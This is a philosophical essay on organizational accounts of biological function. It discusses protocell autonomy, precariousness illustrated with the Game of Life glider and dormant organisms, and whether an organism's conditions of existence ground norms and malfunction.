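*On the origin of autonomy* (Moreno, 2014) describes the same change as a shift in where control comes from. Outside conditions essentially drive non-living chemistry, whereas the processes in an organism run under many constraints that the organism creates and maintains. An autocatalytic network in a rock pore would be somewhere in between, because it makes its own catalysts but the rock stops them from washing away.

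A system with basic autonomy also makes its own container. Under the 2004 definition, it builds and maintains itself as an integrated, active unit through "endergonic-exergonic couplings", in which reactions that release free energy drive reactions that require it. These couplings connect the processes that build the system to one another and to the system's exchanges with its surroundings.

Ruiz-Mirazo (2014) stresses in *Protocellular autonomy* that an autonomous system, like a self-maintaining one, can depend on its surroundings. A cell takes in materials and energy and uses them to make the membrane, proteins and other parts that determine how it interacts with those surroundings. On this view, an animal can be fully autonomous even though it has to eat, but a chemical network that needs a rock pore to contain it can't, because it doesn't make its own boundary.

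### The minimal protocell

A protocell is a simple compartment with some of the chemistry of a cell. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues argue that a protocell with basic autonomy would need at least a membrane, a set of catalysts and a set of energy currencies. They derive these requirements from three problems that any such system would have to solve.

One of the problems comes from the membrane itself. It has to keep large molecules in, or they would become too dilute to react, but it lets water through. As the reactions inside produce more dissolved molecules, water flows in. The pressure that this can build up is roughly

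Π = cRT

where c is the difference in concentration between inside and outside. A difference of 0.1 moles per litre at room temperature gives about 2.4 atmospheres, and a membrane made of fats tears after stretching by a few per cent. This is the osmotic crisis. The protocell has to let some molecules out, make new membrane as it swells, or both.

The protocell also has to coordinate its reactions. If it makes fats much faster than the molecules inside, its membrane crumples, and if it makes them much more slowly, the membrane bursts. Catalysts determine how fast each reaction goes, and some can change their activity when conditions change. In the 2004 scheme, the catalysts also carry molecules across the membrane, which helps with the osmotic problem. The first catalysts needn't have been as large as the enzyme hexokinase. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues think short chains of a few units could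 have been enough.

The remaining problem is the transfer of energy, since many of the reactions that build parts don't happen by themselves. Biochemistry textbooks give these changes in free energy for the hexokinase reaction, under standard conditions:

- Glucose + phosphate → glucose phosphate + water: +13.8 kilojoules per mole
- ATP + water → ADP + phosphate: −30.5 kilojoules per mole
- Glucose + ATP → glucose phosphate + ADP: −16.7 kilojoules per mole

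The third line is the sum of the other two. Because the total is negative, the combined reaction can go forward even though attaching free phosphate to glucose can't. To be coupled, the two reactions must also share a step, the transfer of phosphate from ATP to glucose, which is unlikely without hexokinase.

The energy available from ATP also depends on how much of everything is present:

ΔG = −30.5 + RT ln([ADP][phosphate]/[ATP])

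In a cell with 5 millimoles per litre of ATP, 5 of phosphate and 0.5 of ADP, ΔG for ATP hydrolysis at 25 °C is about −49 kilojoules per mole. At equilibrium it would be zero, and ATP couldn't drive anything. To reach equilibrium, the ratio [ADP][phosphate]/[ATP] would have to increase several hundred million-fold. ATP is useful only because the cell keeps remaking it, which holds this ratio far below its equilibrium value.

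According to the 2004 paper, a protocell needs two kinds of energy currency. One is a water-soluble molecule, such as ATP or the simpler pyrophosphate, that can reach reactions anywhere in the protocell. The other is a difference in proton or sodium ion concentration across the membrane, which can drive transport. Modern cells can convert each into the other. With a typical 160 millivolts across the membrane, a mole of protons flowing in releases about 15 kilojoules, so making one ATP at the concentrations above takes a little over three protons.

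This list gives some support to the complaint about autopoiesis. A gradient needs a membrane that doesn't leak, the membrane needs catalysts to make it and to carry molecules across it, and the catalysts need energy from the gradient or from something like ATP. A diagram that shows only which components produce which leaves out all of these dependencies. But the argument starts from what a chemical cell in water needs, so it doesn't show that every self-producing system would need a membrane and two energy currencies.

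In *Chemical roots of biological evolution*, Ruiz-Mirazo, Briones and de la Escosura (2017) later turned the three components into kinds of control: kinetic, spatial and energetic. They added control of variability, by which a protocell passes its features on to its offspring. They also suggested substances that could have filled ATP's role on the early Earth, such as cyanamide, a small reactive molecule that can prepare other molecules to join together.

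### Which parts the system has to make

The 2017 review applies the organizational definition of function to chemistry. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues think it is hard, perhaps impossible, to find a natural system with only one or two functions. In their view, the parts of a protocell that have functions should derive from its network of reactions, or at least "be directly involved in" that network, but the protocell doesn't have to make everything it contains.

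According to the 2009 paper, oxygen has no function, even though it is directly involved in human metabolism. Oxygen doesn't meet the definition of a constraint, because the body uses it up. The iron atom at the centre of some enzymes does survive the reaction, but no organism makes iron. It seems right to say that the cell makes the constraint by putting the atom in the right place. But then "building its own parts" can sometimes mean arranging parts that came from elsewhere, and it isn't obvious how much arranging is enough.

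### A laboratory test and a computer model

IAS-Research, the group at the University of the Basque Country where Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo have worked, has also contributed to experiments. In *Fatty acids' double role in the prebiotic formation of a hydrophobic dipeptide* (2016), Murillo-Sánchez, Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues report joining two amino acid derivatives in water, with and without fatty acids. Fatty acids are simple fats that form small hollow spheres, called vesicles, above a certain concentration. They raised the yield of the joined product only above that concentration, and other soap-like molecules didn't raise it. The product also tended to collect in the vesicles' membranes.

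The result suggests that an early membrane could have helped to make peptides, the short chains from which proteins may have developed, as well as holding molecules in. It supports an arrow in the graph from membrane to peptide, but not one from peptide to membrane, because the researchers supplied the membrane's fatty acids. They also supplied one of the amino acids in a reactive form that already had the free energy needed for joining.

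A computer model that Ruiz-Mirazo and Fabio Mavelli published in 2008 includes an influence in the other direction. Peptides in a fatty acid membrane help raw materials get in and reduce the osmotic imbalance. The model shows that this arrangement is consistent in theory, but it is much harder to find real molecules that do all of this at once, starting from simple ingredients.

### Why a protocell might not be alive

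Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues would not consider a protocell alive even if it met every requirement so far. It could grow and divide, but it would have no reliable way to pass on improvements in its chemistry, and copying errors would matter more as its parts became more complicated. They hold that basic autonomy is necessary but not sufficient for open-ended evolution.

They think two further steps are required. First, the protocell makes molecules that act as templates for copies of themselves, as RNA can. Then it comes to use one kind of molecule for templates and another for catalysis. A good template has a uniform shape and doesn't react much, whereas good catalysts need many different shapes with reactive sites. Cells now store genetic information in DNA and do most of their catalysis with proteins. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2010) repeat that neither basic autonomy nor open-ended evolution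 is enough by itself to define life.

The 2004 paper concedes that people who found such protocells on Mars might well call them living. The theory of function can be applied without deciding whether they are. The 2009 conditions don't require genes or evolution, and a protocell's membrane and catalysts could satisfy all three. So parts with functions of their own may have existed before life did.

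### Does self-construction have to be chemical?

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues claim that only a chemical system can reach even the stronger kind of self-maintenance, partly because a system that controls the flow through it needs many different constraints. They think merely moving bodies around can't produce enough of them, but chemical reactions can, because they make new kinds of molecule with new properties.

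In a note they describe as a very condensed argument, they add that the parts of such a system, including those that control what crosses its boundary, would not last without continuous turnover. The system therefore has to keep remaking them by transforming matter, which is chemistry.

The argument from turnover does not fully support this conclusion. A whirlpool constantly replaces its water without any chemical change, and a machine could replace its worn parts from a pile of spares just by moving them. Someone has to make the spares, and a machine that made them from raw ore would need chemistry. But it would need chemistry because it starts from raw materials, not because its parts are unstable, just as the steelworks described earlier would still need a furnace even though its alloy lasts ten thousand years.

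The argument from variety seems stronger, because it explains why a whirlpool, which makes only one constraint, doesn't count. But it is a claim about what non-chemical systems can do, so a good enough counterexample would refute it. Elsewhere, the paper more cautiously describes self-construction outside chemistry as "rather difficult – if not impossible". Mossio and Bich likewise call closure outside biology highly unlikely, but don't rule it out.

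*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible counterexample. A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, and a dusty plasma also contains small charged grains. The grains would normally repel one another, but ions and electrons streaming onto them shift the charges around each grain, and at some distances the grains attract. Earlier work suggested that the grains can form helical strings, which steer the stream of ions that holds them together. When the stream stops, the grains disperse.

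Hinrichs and colleagues present plasmas as an example of a work–constraint cycle without biological chemistry. They write in their abstract that plasmas "satisfy every admissibility condition for minimal physical autonomy", but they don't claim that plasmas are alive. The conditions include a steady flow of energy, closure, and maintaining information that would otherwise disappear.

The evidence is weaker than that sentence suggests. Hinrichs and colleagues point out that in the laboratory, people supply the radio-frequency voltage and gas flow that make the ions stream. An organism also needs energy from outside, so this wouldn't matter if the plasma made the parts that take the energy in. But it doesn't make the electrodes, the chamber or the grains. The flow maintains the grains' arrangement, while the grains themselves remain when the power goes off.

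The preprint's measurements come from computer models, not plasmas. Hinrichs and colleagues tested their measures of closure on a convection pattern, which they expected to lack closure, and a self-maintaining pattern, which they expected to have it. Their definition of closure requires a positive score for upkeep of information, but the convection pattern scored +0.69 and the self-maintaining pattern scored −0.69. The scores for sensitivity to noise were also the opposite of what they had predicted, and the direct measure of closure was nearly the same for both patterns (0.948 and 0.988). They conclude that they were mostly measuring how active a pattern was, and they withdraw any claim to have measured a difference in closure.

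Even the self-maintaining pattern doesn't help the case against chemistry much, because it came from the Gray–Scott model, which describes an autocatalytic chemical reaction.

If the helical strings form as the preprint describes, the graph contains one constraint, the string, and a flow that it steers, which is about as much as a candle flame has. For closure in Montévil and Mossio's sense, the plasma would need several constraints that each help to make the others. The preprint mentions other structures, such as dust-free voids with sharp edges, but it doesn't trace how either strings or voids might help to make the other. An experimenter could look for such dependence by removing one kind of structure while leaving the voltage and gas flow unchanged, and checking whether the other kind disappears.

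## Precariousness, or what would decay if the activity stopped

The third physical condition is precariousness. A system is precarious if its parts or processes would run down without the activity of the whole. If a cell stops making proteins, for example, the ones it already has go on working for a while but eventually break down.

### From Jonas to Di Paolo

Enactive writers took much of this idea from Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who published *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. Jonas started from metabolism. A stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an animal replaces its matter throughout its life, so what persists must be its form, the arrangement that each new batch of matter takes on. Jonas described this as a kind of freedom, since the form doesn't depend on any particular batch. But the form always needs some matter, and the animal is always losing what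 it has, so on his view it has to keep taking in more to go on existing. He called this combination of freedom and need "needful freedom".

*The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas* (Marcos, 2023) outlines criticisms of Jonas for applying the word "freedom" to organisms and for saying nothing about reproduction. The physical claim that an organism keeps its form while matter passes through it can be made without that word, but it needs a test that distinguishes organisms from things like waterfalls. A waterfall also keeps its form while water passes through it, but it doesn't have to do anything.

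*Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) quotes a 2009 version of Ezequiel Di Paolo's definition of an autonomous system, in which the system consists of several processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious circumstances". The processes must form an operationally closed network, in which each process depends on at least one other and is a condition for at least one other. The circumstances are precarious if, without this mutual support, "the same processes would tend to run down".

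A diagram of which processes support which can show operational closure, but not precariousness, which depends on what would happen if that support were missing. In the simplified bacterium described earlier, an arrow runs from the ribosomes to the transporter because ribosomes make transporters. The arrow would be there whether a transporter lasted an hour or a million years, but if it lasted a million years, sugar would keep entering the cell after the ribosomes stopped working.

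*Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) attributes to Di Paolo and Thompson the view that the entire system cannot exist if any of the enabling relations ceases to hold. This seems too strict for animals, since someone who goes blind has lost many enabling relations and still exists. The 2009 wording is easier to satisfy because it requires only that a process would run down without the others, which allows for a body that can do without some of its processes.

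*Pregnant Agencies*, a paper on interactions between mother and fetus, argues that organisms are precarious mainly because producing themselves and keeping themselves distinct pull in different directions, and too much of either would destroy them. The osmotic crisis of the protocell is a fair illustration, since the membrane has to admit material for the reactions inside but would not be a boundary if it let everything through. This tension helps explain why a cell's upkeep never ends. The paper also claims that only living systems actively counteract dissipation, which is harder to accept because a candle flame melts and vaporizes its own fuel. For a theory of function, the simpler idea that organisms decay when their activity stops seems to be enough.

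### Fragile, mortal and endangered things

A vase breaks if someone drops it, but nothing the vase does keeps it whole. It is kinetically stable, like a diamond, and can last for thousands of years without doing anything. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) traces the contrast between inert and actively maintained structures to Ilya Prigogine, the chemist who coined the term "dissipative structure". Di Paolo and colleagues make a similar point about a crystal growing in a solution. The crystal organizes itself and persists, but once formed, it stays as it is and does not regenerate the processes that formed it.

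Precariousness is different from mortality. A carbon-14 atom is mortal but not precarious, because it will decay sooner or later, with a half-life of about 5,700 years, and no activity of the atom postpones this. A hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, could in principle be precarious without being mortal. Hydra show hardly any sign of ageing in the laboratory, and one that always had food and met no accident might live indefinitely, but at any moment a few weeks without food would kill it. *Motility at the origin of life* warns against treating life as essentially a matter of stability, because then "the immortality enjoyed by non-living matter" would be a goal that organisms always fail to reach.

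A system is precarious if it would decay once its own activity stopped, even if its surroundings stayed the same. This differs from risk, which depends on the surroundings. A bacterium in fresh, warm broth is precarious even though it is in very little danger. A vase on a high shelf in an earthquake is in great danger but is not precarious, because it does not rely on any activity of its own to stay intact.

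*Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) distinguishes two sources for the limits within which a cell can survive. In most computer models of cells, the modeller imposes the limits, for example by removing a cell when its ATP or oxygen falls below some threshold. Without that rule, the simulated cell would carry on. The paper calls this extrinsic viability. In intrinsic viability, the limits lie wherever the network of processes that regenerates the cell breaks down, so the model needs no explicit rule for death. Precariousness requires intrinsic limits. A program that an operator will delete if it fails a test is therefore at risk, but that rule doesn't make it precarious.

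### Three fragilities of a glider

Beer and Di Paolo distinguish three kinds of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic, and illustrate each with a toy model. They argue that the kinds differ in which aspects of a system are fixed by its definition and which are emergent and so liable to disintegrate without upkeep.

Their model is a glider in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It takes place on a grid of squares, each either on or off. Every square has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the squares update at once by two rules:

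- A square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it goes off.
- A square that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

A glider consists of five squares that are on. One step looks like this, with # for on:

```
Before       After
. # . .      . . . .
. . # .      # . # .
# # # .      . # # .
. . . .      . # . .
```

In a glider's first step, three squares stay on, two go off and two come on. After three more steps the original shape is back, one square further down and one further to the right. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) points out that gliders arise by themselves from small random patterns.

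The obvious way to test the glider as a whole is to damage it. Turning off one square of the "before" pattern, on an otherwise empty grid, has these results:

| Square turned off | What becomes of the rest |
|---|---|
| Top row | a ring of six squares that never changes |
| Second row | four short bars that keep flipping between upright and flat |
| Bottom left | a two-by-two block that never changes |
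| Bottom centre | nothing is left after two steps |
| Bottom right | nothing is left after three steps |

None of the five results is a glider. Damage can also come from outside, and its effect then depends on exactly where it occurs. Suppose a stray square is on, two rows below and two columns to the right of the glider's bottom right square. It goes off at the next step, and the glider travels on. If the stray square is one column further left, it turns on an extra square next to the glider, and within five steps the whole grid is empty.

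*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides all possible perturbations into destructive and nondestructive in this way. The game's rules don't specify when a glider dies. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derive the dividing line from the glider's own operational closure. McShaffrey and colleagues treat the layer of off squares around the glider as a sort of membrane, so both stray squares belong to its environment.

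On a natural reading, these tests reveal systemic fragility, meaning that the whole is liable to fall apart. A vase is fragile in this way too, so precariousness must involve something more.

Processual fragility concerns the separate processes that make up the whole. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, uses a notation of Beer's in which a process is what happens to one square, given its eight neighbours. The process may produce an on square, destroy one, or maintain the square as it is. One process enables another when its product is one of the squares the other depends on at the next step. A process can be tested for fragility by removing the processes that enable it. The lowest square in the "after" pattern came on because the three squares above it were on, and it would have stayed off without them. Any on square by itself goes off at the next step.

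The result depends on the rules. In a variant called Life without Death, on squares never go off. A pattern there could still lose its shape as new squares came on around it, but no square would need its neighbours in order to stay on. The persistence of an on square is built into the variant's rules, while in the ordinary game it is emergent and needs constant support. This is probably the easiest way to see why Beer and Di Paolo tie fragility to what a system's definition takes for granted.

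The two-by-two block in the Game of Life looks inert, but each of its squares stays on only because its three neighbours are on. If one square is turned off, the others restore it at the next step, but if two are turned off, the remaining two disappear. So one can't tell whether something is precarious by watching whether it moves. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that blocks, gliders and the flipping bars all meet Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis, and conjectures that every still, oscillating or travelling pattern in the game does.

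Di Paolo introduced precariousness in 2008 partly to exclude self-sustaining patterns on a grid of this kind, but gliders and even blocks seem to pass the test for processes. Only a thermodynamic condition could exclude them.

The game has no energy, but it does have some analogues of thermodynamic behavior. On squares tend to go off when left alone, and an empty region stays empty, so emptiness is roughly analogous to equilibrium. The game also loses information. A grid with a single on square and a grid with none both lead to an empty grid, so one can't tell from the result which came before, much as one can't tell from a cup of coffee at room temperature how hot it used to be.

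But the Game of Life has no analogue of food, so a glider on an endless empty grid goes on forever. Only a collision can destroy it, which may happen soon in a crowded region. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, explains how the density of gliders changes over time as they are created, persist and are destroyed. The squares, the rules and the clock that updates them are hardwired and don't wear out. A cell, by contrast, has to replace the enzymes that carry out its reactions.

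Physics is hardwired for a cell too, since atoms don't wear out and the cell does nothing to maintain the laws of chemistry. This is a good objection to the idea that a glider isn't precarious at all. But it seems most reasonable to say that a glider's processes are precarious while the glider fails the requirement to be far from equilibrium, because no energy or matter passes through it. If so, precariousness alone can't exclude patterns on a grid from the theory, and the other physical conditions are needed too.

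### Organisms that stop

Some organisms seem able to stop their metabolism without dying, which Jonas said an organism can't do. When a *Bacillus* bacterium runs out of food, it can divide into a large compartment and a small one. The large one, the mother cell, surrounds the small one, helps build a tough coat around it and then bursts, leaving a spore with a nearly dry core and almost no metabolism. Tardigrades, eight-legged animals about half a millimetre long, do something similar when the moss they live in dries out. They pull in their legs, lose almost all their water and stay that way until it rains.

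Spores can survive for a very long time, but nobody knows how long. In 2014, Charles Cockell, Ralf Moeller and their colleagues began a 500-year experiment on dried *Bacillus subtilis* spores in sealed vials. The first tests, after two years, found no significant loss of viability. In 1995, Raúl Cano and Monica Borucki reported growing bacteria from spores inside a bee in amber 25 to 40 million years old, and five years later Russell Vreeland and colleagues reported reviving a bacterium from a salt crystal about 250 million years old. Other researchers have questioned both results, largely because younger bacteria could have contaminated the samples.

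The reliable records for tardigrades kept dry at ordinary temperatures are closer to ten years. The figure of 120 years often given in popular accounts comes from a 1948 report of slight movement in an animal from old museum moss. Tardigrades can survive longer in the cold. In 2016, Megumu Tsujimoto and colleagues described tardigrades that revived after just over 30 years in frozen moss, and at least one laid eggs that hatched.

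Such records describe rare survivors. If nine spores in ten died every century, a sample of 100 million would still have about one survivor after 800 years. But even an ordinary spore outlasts any active bacterium that has stopped feeding, and a defender of the precariousness condition has to address this.

The claim that living things have to keep acting could be defended by saying that a dormant organism is only potentially alive. On this view, a tardigrade stops living when it dries out and starts again when it gets wet. But a revived tardigrade seems to be the same animal as before. If so, its structure has preserved its identity through years of inactivity, which is how Jonas thought stones persist. The view also makes some functions hard to explain. A spore's coat protects the DNA inside, most of all while the spore is dormant. If no living system exists at that time, it's hard to say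 what the coat is helping to maintain.

Another reply is that a dormant spore does decay, but slowly. Background radiation and stray chemical reactions damage the DNA in a dry spore, and the spore can't repair the damage until it germinates. This is true, but it only shows that a spore doesn't last forever, which is also true of a vase. While the spore is dormant, its activity has already stopped and isn't holding the damage back, so its slow decline isn't something that would begin if the activity stopped.

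A better reply combines the damage with the repair and attributes precariousness to the life cycle. Suppose that damage builds up in a dormant cell at a steady rate d, and that the cell can repair at most an amount D when it wakes. Then it has to wake within a time

t = D/d

or it never will. Over the whole cycle, periods of activity keep the organism going, and without them it would come to an end, even if it can skip activity for a decade or a century. Activity also prepares the way for dormancy. Many tardigrades die if they dry too quickly, because they need time to change shape and to make protective molecules. And a tardigrade whose metabolism stops while it is still wet will rot within days. It escapes this only by first getting rid of the water that most of the decay depends on.

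McShaffrey and colleagues report that researchers have suggested dormant yeast cells pass from dormancy to death as they lose the ability to express genes, or make working products from their DNA. If so, a dormant cell must keep its capacity to start up again in order to survive. McShaffrey and colleagues also note that the near absence of metabolism makes it hard to judge whether a spore is still viable, so in practice the line between dormancy and death may be hard to find even if it exists.

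The life-cycle reply works best for the tardigrade, since its wet and dry periods belong to the life of one animal. The spore is a harder case because the mother cell made most of the coat and then burst. Taken by itself, the spore neither produced its coat nor maintains it, so the coat fails condition C2. The coat passes if the mother cell and the spore count as phases of one larger system, but that widens the system in the same way as Mossio and colleagues' unfinished reply about ovaries. The life-cycle reply also sets no limit on how long or how frequent the inactive periods may be.

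### Parts that outlast the body

Durable parts raise the question for organisms that never go dormant. Bone gets much of its strength from crystals of calcium phosphate, which can survive in the ground for thousands of years. In a living adult, some cells keep dissolving old bone while others lay down new bone, replacing about a tenth of the skeleton every year. Living bone is therefore arguably under constant maintenance, even though its mineral would last without it.

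Tooth enamel clearly has a function, so functional parts don't all have to be perishable and continually renewed. The cells that make enamel are gone by the time the tooth comes through the gum. Saliva can restore a little mineral to the surface, but the body can't rebuild enamel that has worn away. Enamel is also the part of a skeleton most likely to survive as a fossil.

Enamel can exist without the rest of the animal. This counts against the condensed argument by Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues that the parts of a self-maintaining system would not last without continuous turnover. It may also count against a remark by Di Paolo and colleagues that no component is "strictly self-standing in the absence of the whole network", though the definition of precariousness is about processes, such as chewing, which does need the rest of the animal.

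So perhaps only the whole has to be perishable. Suppose that each part the system can't do without would last a time t₁, t₂ and so on if nothing renewed it. Then the system would last

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

after its activity stopped. The part that fails soonest settles the matter, however long the teeth would last. A working heart uses about as much ATP every ten seconds as it contains, so it has to keep making more. Animal cells without ATP stop pumping out sodium, take in water and swell, and before long their membranes fail.

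This version is more plausible, but it may be too easy to satisfy. Suppose we add a single rubber seal that rots in a month to the furnace of the self-building steelworks described earlier, and the steelworks makes and fits the replacements. T drops from ten thousand years to one month, and the steelworks now seems precarious. But it would be odd if adding a rubber seal gave every girder in the building a function of its own.

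A defender could accept this result, because the girders now hold up a factory that has to keep running to remain able to run. But when the seal rots, the steelworks stops with its building and machines otherwise intact, and a new seal would be enough to restart the furnace. When an animal's heart stops for good, the failure spreads. Cells swell and burst, their own enzymes digest them, and soon a fresh supply of ATP could no longer restart anything. The formula for T gives only the time until the first indispensable part fails, so it leaves out what happens to the others.

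The requirement should probably fall between the two versions. Some parts can be as durable as enamel, as long as enough of the others would decay during a long stop to destroy the organization, not just interrupt it. This excludes the steelworks with one rubber seal and includes a wet tardigrade. It doesn't set an exact number of perishable parts, and a factory with many rotting components would be a borderline case.

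## The argument from possible decay to norms

An animal that stops eating dies, and a flame that stops melting wax goes out. Organizational theorists think that facts like these can explain why the parts of an animal ought to do some things and not others. Combined with the condition that the system can perish, their reasoning has five steps:

1. A self-maintaining system goes on existing only because of what it does.
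2. So what it does matters to its own existence.
3. So there is a standard for its activity that no observer chose, which is that the activity should keep the system in existence.
4. A system that would persist anyway has no such standard.
5. So only self-maintaining systems that can perish have parts with intrinsic functions.

The first three steps follow Mossio and colleagues, who write that a self-maintaining system's activity has an "intrinsic relevance" for the system, and that the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) repeat this reasoning in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* and describe such systems as "essentially precarious".

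Steps 4 and 5 don't follow from the first three, so they need separate support. Even if every perishable, self-maintaining system has a standard of its own, other things might have one too, just as the fact that all dogs have hearts doesn't show that cats lack them.

Step 1 is the least controversial because it requires only that a system's activity be necessary, not sufficient, for its existence. That seems true of any animal, leaving dormant organisms aside.

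### Why a condition of existence should count as a norm

"Matters" in step 2 can mean "makes a difference" or "is important". A flame's activity uncontroversially makes a difference to whether the flame continues, but a standard seems to require more. A flame must melt wax to keep burning, but it doesn't follow that it ought to keep burning. Likewise, an icicle lasts only if the air stays below freezing, but it does nothing wrong by melting. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, makes the same point about a planet whose orbit becomes unstable.

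One reply is that the icicle depends on the air, whereas the flame depends on its own activity. This difference explains why the standard would belong to the flame and not to its surroundings, but not why going out would be a failure.

Peter McLaughlin, whose 2001 book Saborido and colleagues discuss, argues that a self-reproducing system has a good of its own. An organism's characteristic activity is to reproduce itself, so whatever is good for that activity is good for the organism. He accepts that a non-living system could have a good in the same way. But someone who doubts that persisting is good for a flame will probably also doubt that it is good for the flame's characteristic activity.

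Barandiaran compares norms to what Kant called conditions of possibility. An animal would not be here to be described unless its parts had already met certain requirements. He doesn't think these requirements cause the parts to behave as they do, since only the actual activity, such as a heart's pumping, has effects. The comparison helps explain why the standard isn't arbitrary, but an icicle wouldn't be here either unless the air had already been cold. The reply therefore still relies on the difference between what a system does and what merely happens to it.

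It may be best to read "norm" in a weak sense, as a standard for comparing better and worse performances that doesn't imply anyone should care which occurs. A house fire that runs out of fuel has failed by the standard in step 3, but nobody has any reason to relight it. This weak sense is enough to distinguish a heart's pumping from the noise it makes, which is what a theory of function needs, but it doesn't show that the system has interests.

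The same question arises for the selected-effects account, which holds that a heart ought to pump because hearts would not have been selected if earlier ones hadn't pumped. This is also a condition of existence, although it concerns ancestors. If a condition of existence can never be a norm, that is a problem for both accounts.

### How parts of a living animal can malfunction

The standard in step 3 must also allow for failure in an animal that is still alive, since doctors treat living patients for heart disease. But if a heart ought to pump because the animal would otherwise die, then the heart of any living animal is apparently pumping well enough.

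In *Biological Autonomy*, Moreno and Mossio draw on Saborido's work to distinguish two orders of norms. First-order norms come from the basic processes that maintain the body, and a part either satisfies them or doesn't. Second-order norms come from regulation, in which one part adjusts what another does. A part malfunctions if it satisfies the first-order norms but fails to change when regulation requires it to.

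Their example is the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. Together these arteries carry about a quarter of a litre of blood a minute at rest, and roughly four times as much in hard exercise. Suppose a man's arteries can carry at most half a litre a minute. They supply all the blood his heart needs while he sits in a chair. When a dog chases him, his nervous system prepares his body to run, but the arteries can't widen enough. They malfunction because they prevent his body from switching from one regime of self-maintenance to another.

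Barandiaran objects that this definition leaves out obvious malfunctions. An artery might be so narrow that it slowly damages the heart even at rest, when no switch is involved. If the nervous system fails to respond to danger, the definition counts this as a malfunction only if another regulator had signaled it to respond. When the artery doesn't widen, the definition gives no way to tell whether the artery or its regulator has malfunctioned. He adds that most regulation is gradual. A heart speeds up and slows down all day without the body switching between distinct regimes.

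He proposes a single set of norms that come in degrees, building on a model he published with Matthew Egbert in 2014. The model uses viability theory, which studies how systems stay within the limits of their survival. In the viable region, a system will survive if conditions stay as they are. In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless something changes. In the terminal region, it is alive but no change can save it. For each state in the precarious region, he asks what steady change would be just enough to save the system. These minimum changes make up what he calls the normative field.

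Barandiaran's own example is a simple chemical model of a cell, but an animal living partly on its reserves shows the same idea with less mathematics. Suppose that it uses m units of energy a day, eats only F units, and has A units in reserve. If it raises its daily intake by r units each day, its reserves fall until intake catches up with use, after (m − F)/r days. By then it has drawn (m − F)²/(2r) units from its reserves, so it survives only if

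r > (m − F)²/(2A)

An animal that uses 10 units, eats 4 and has 36 in reserve must raise its daily intake by more than half a unit each day. If it has only 9 in reserve, it must raise it by more than 2. Once it eats as much as it uses, it no longer has to raise its intake at all. For the animal with 36 units, Barandiaran's terms would apply to its feeding like this:

| Change in daily intake, each day | Verdict |
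|---|---|
| up by 1 unit | functional |
| up by 0.2 units | subfunctional: the right direction, but too slow |
| none | nonfunctional |
| down by 0.5 units | malfunctional: the wrong direction |

This handles the artery that does damage at rest, and it applies to both regulators and the parts they regulate. To find the part at fault, Barandiaran suggests working backwards through the causes and asking which part could have met the demand within its physical limits. A cell may be short of food, for example, because its membrane takes food in too slowly or because the cell fails to swim to where there is enough.

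His approach has more trouble when one part makes up for another. If one kidney fails, the other can grow and filter more blood, so the body may be in no immediate danger. Barandiaran replies that the extra work eventually scars the remaining kidney, and that the paired blood vessels also show that the body presupposes two. But many people who donate a kidney live about as long as anyone else, and the way the vessels are arranged doesn't show that the body needs both kidneys to survive. If the second kidney could take over without harm, it would be hard to say on his account what was wrong with the failed one.

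Someone who loses their sense of smell may never come near the precarious region either. The 2009 paper's treatment of blindness seems to work better here, because a person who can't smell has to find other ways to avoid spoiled food and gas leaks.

### An organism that cannot perish

Suppose a dog becomes indestructible overnight. Its heart beats as before, but its body would stay intact if the heart stopped. On the selected-effects account, pumping is still the heart's function, because the dog's ancestry hasn't changed, but Step 4 implies that the heart has lost this function.

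A defender of step 4 can accept that result. Mossio and colleagues already hold that a trait that has become useless had a function but no longer has one. But whether the dog's heart is useless depends on what else would stop if the heart stopped.

Perhaps the dog's muscles still need oxygen to contract. If its heart stops, the dog lies still, preserved, until someone starts the heart again. So the heart doesn't keep the body in existence, but it does keep the dog breathing, digesting and running. These processes still depend on one another, so they are precarious by Di Paolo's definition even though the body is not. Many people would say that this heart's function is still to pump blood.

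Or perhaps the dog would keep running and barking no matter what its heart did. Then nothing would depend on the pumping, and it would be much easier to agree that the heart has lost its function.

The dog that needs its heart to run and the steelworks whose alloy lasts ten thousand years can both stop working without falling apart. So anyone who thinks that this dog's heart is still for pumping has some reason to think that the steelworks' furnace can have a function of its own, and therefore to drop the requirement that a system's material would decay.

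The best reply is that a function has to explain why the part is there. An ordinary dog has a heart today partly because the heart pumped yesterday, but the indestructible dog would have one anyway. The heart's pumping still explains why the indestructible dog can run, so pumping is a function on the causal-role account, but it no longer explains why the dog has a heart. This reply seems reasonable, but it changes the basis of step 4. The indestructible dog still has activities that can go well or badly, so it lacks the loop from a part's effect back to the part's existence more than it lacks a standard.

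During open-heart surgery, surgeons can stop a real patient's heart for an hour or more while a machine circulates the blood. The patient would survive that period whether or not the heart was beating, but nobody thinks the heart loses its function while it is stopped. Step 4 should therefore apply only when the system doesn't need such activity from anything, not when something else has temporarily taken over.

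Barandiaran discusses a similar case from Wayne Christensen, another organizational theorist, who says that the dysfunction goes away if an artificial heart takes over. Barandiaran points out that it is then unclear what it means to say that a pacemaker needs recharging because the heart is dysfunctional.

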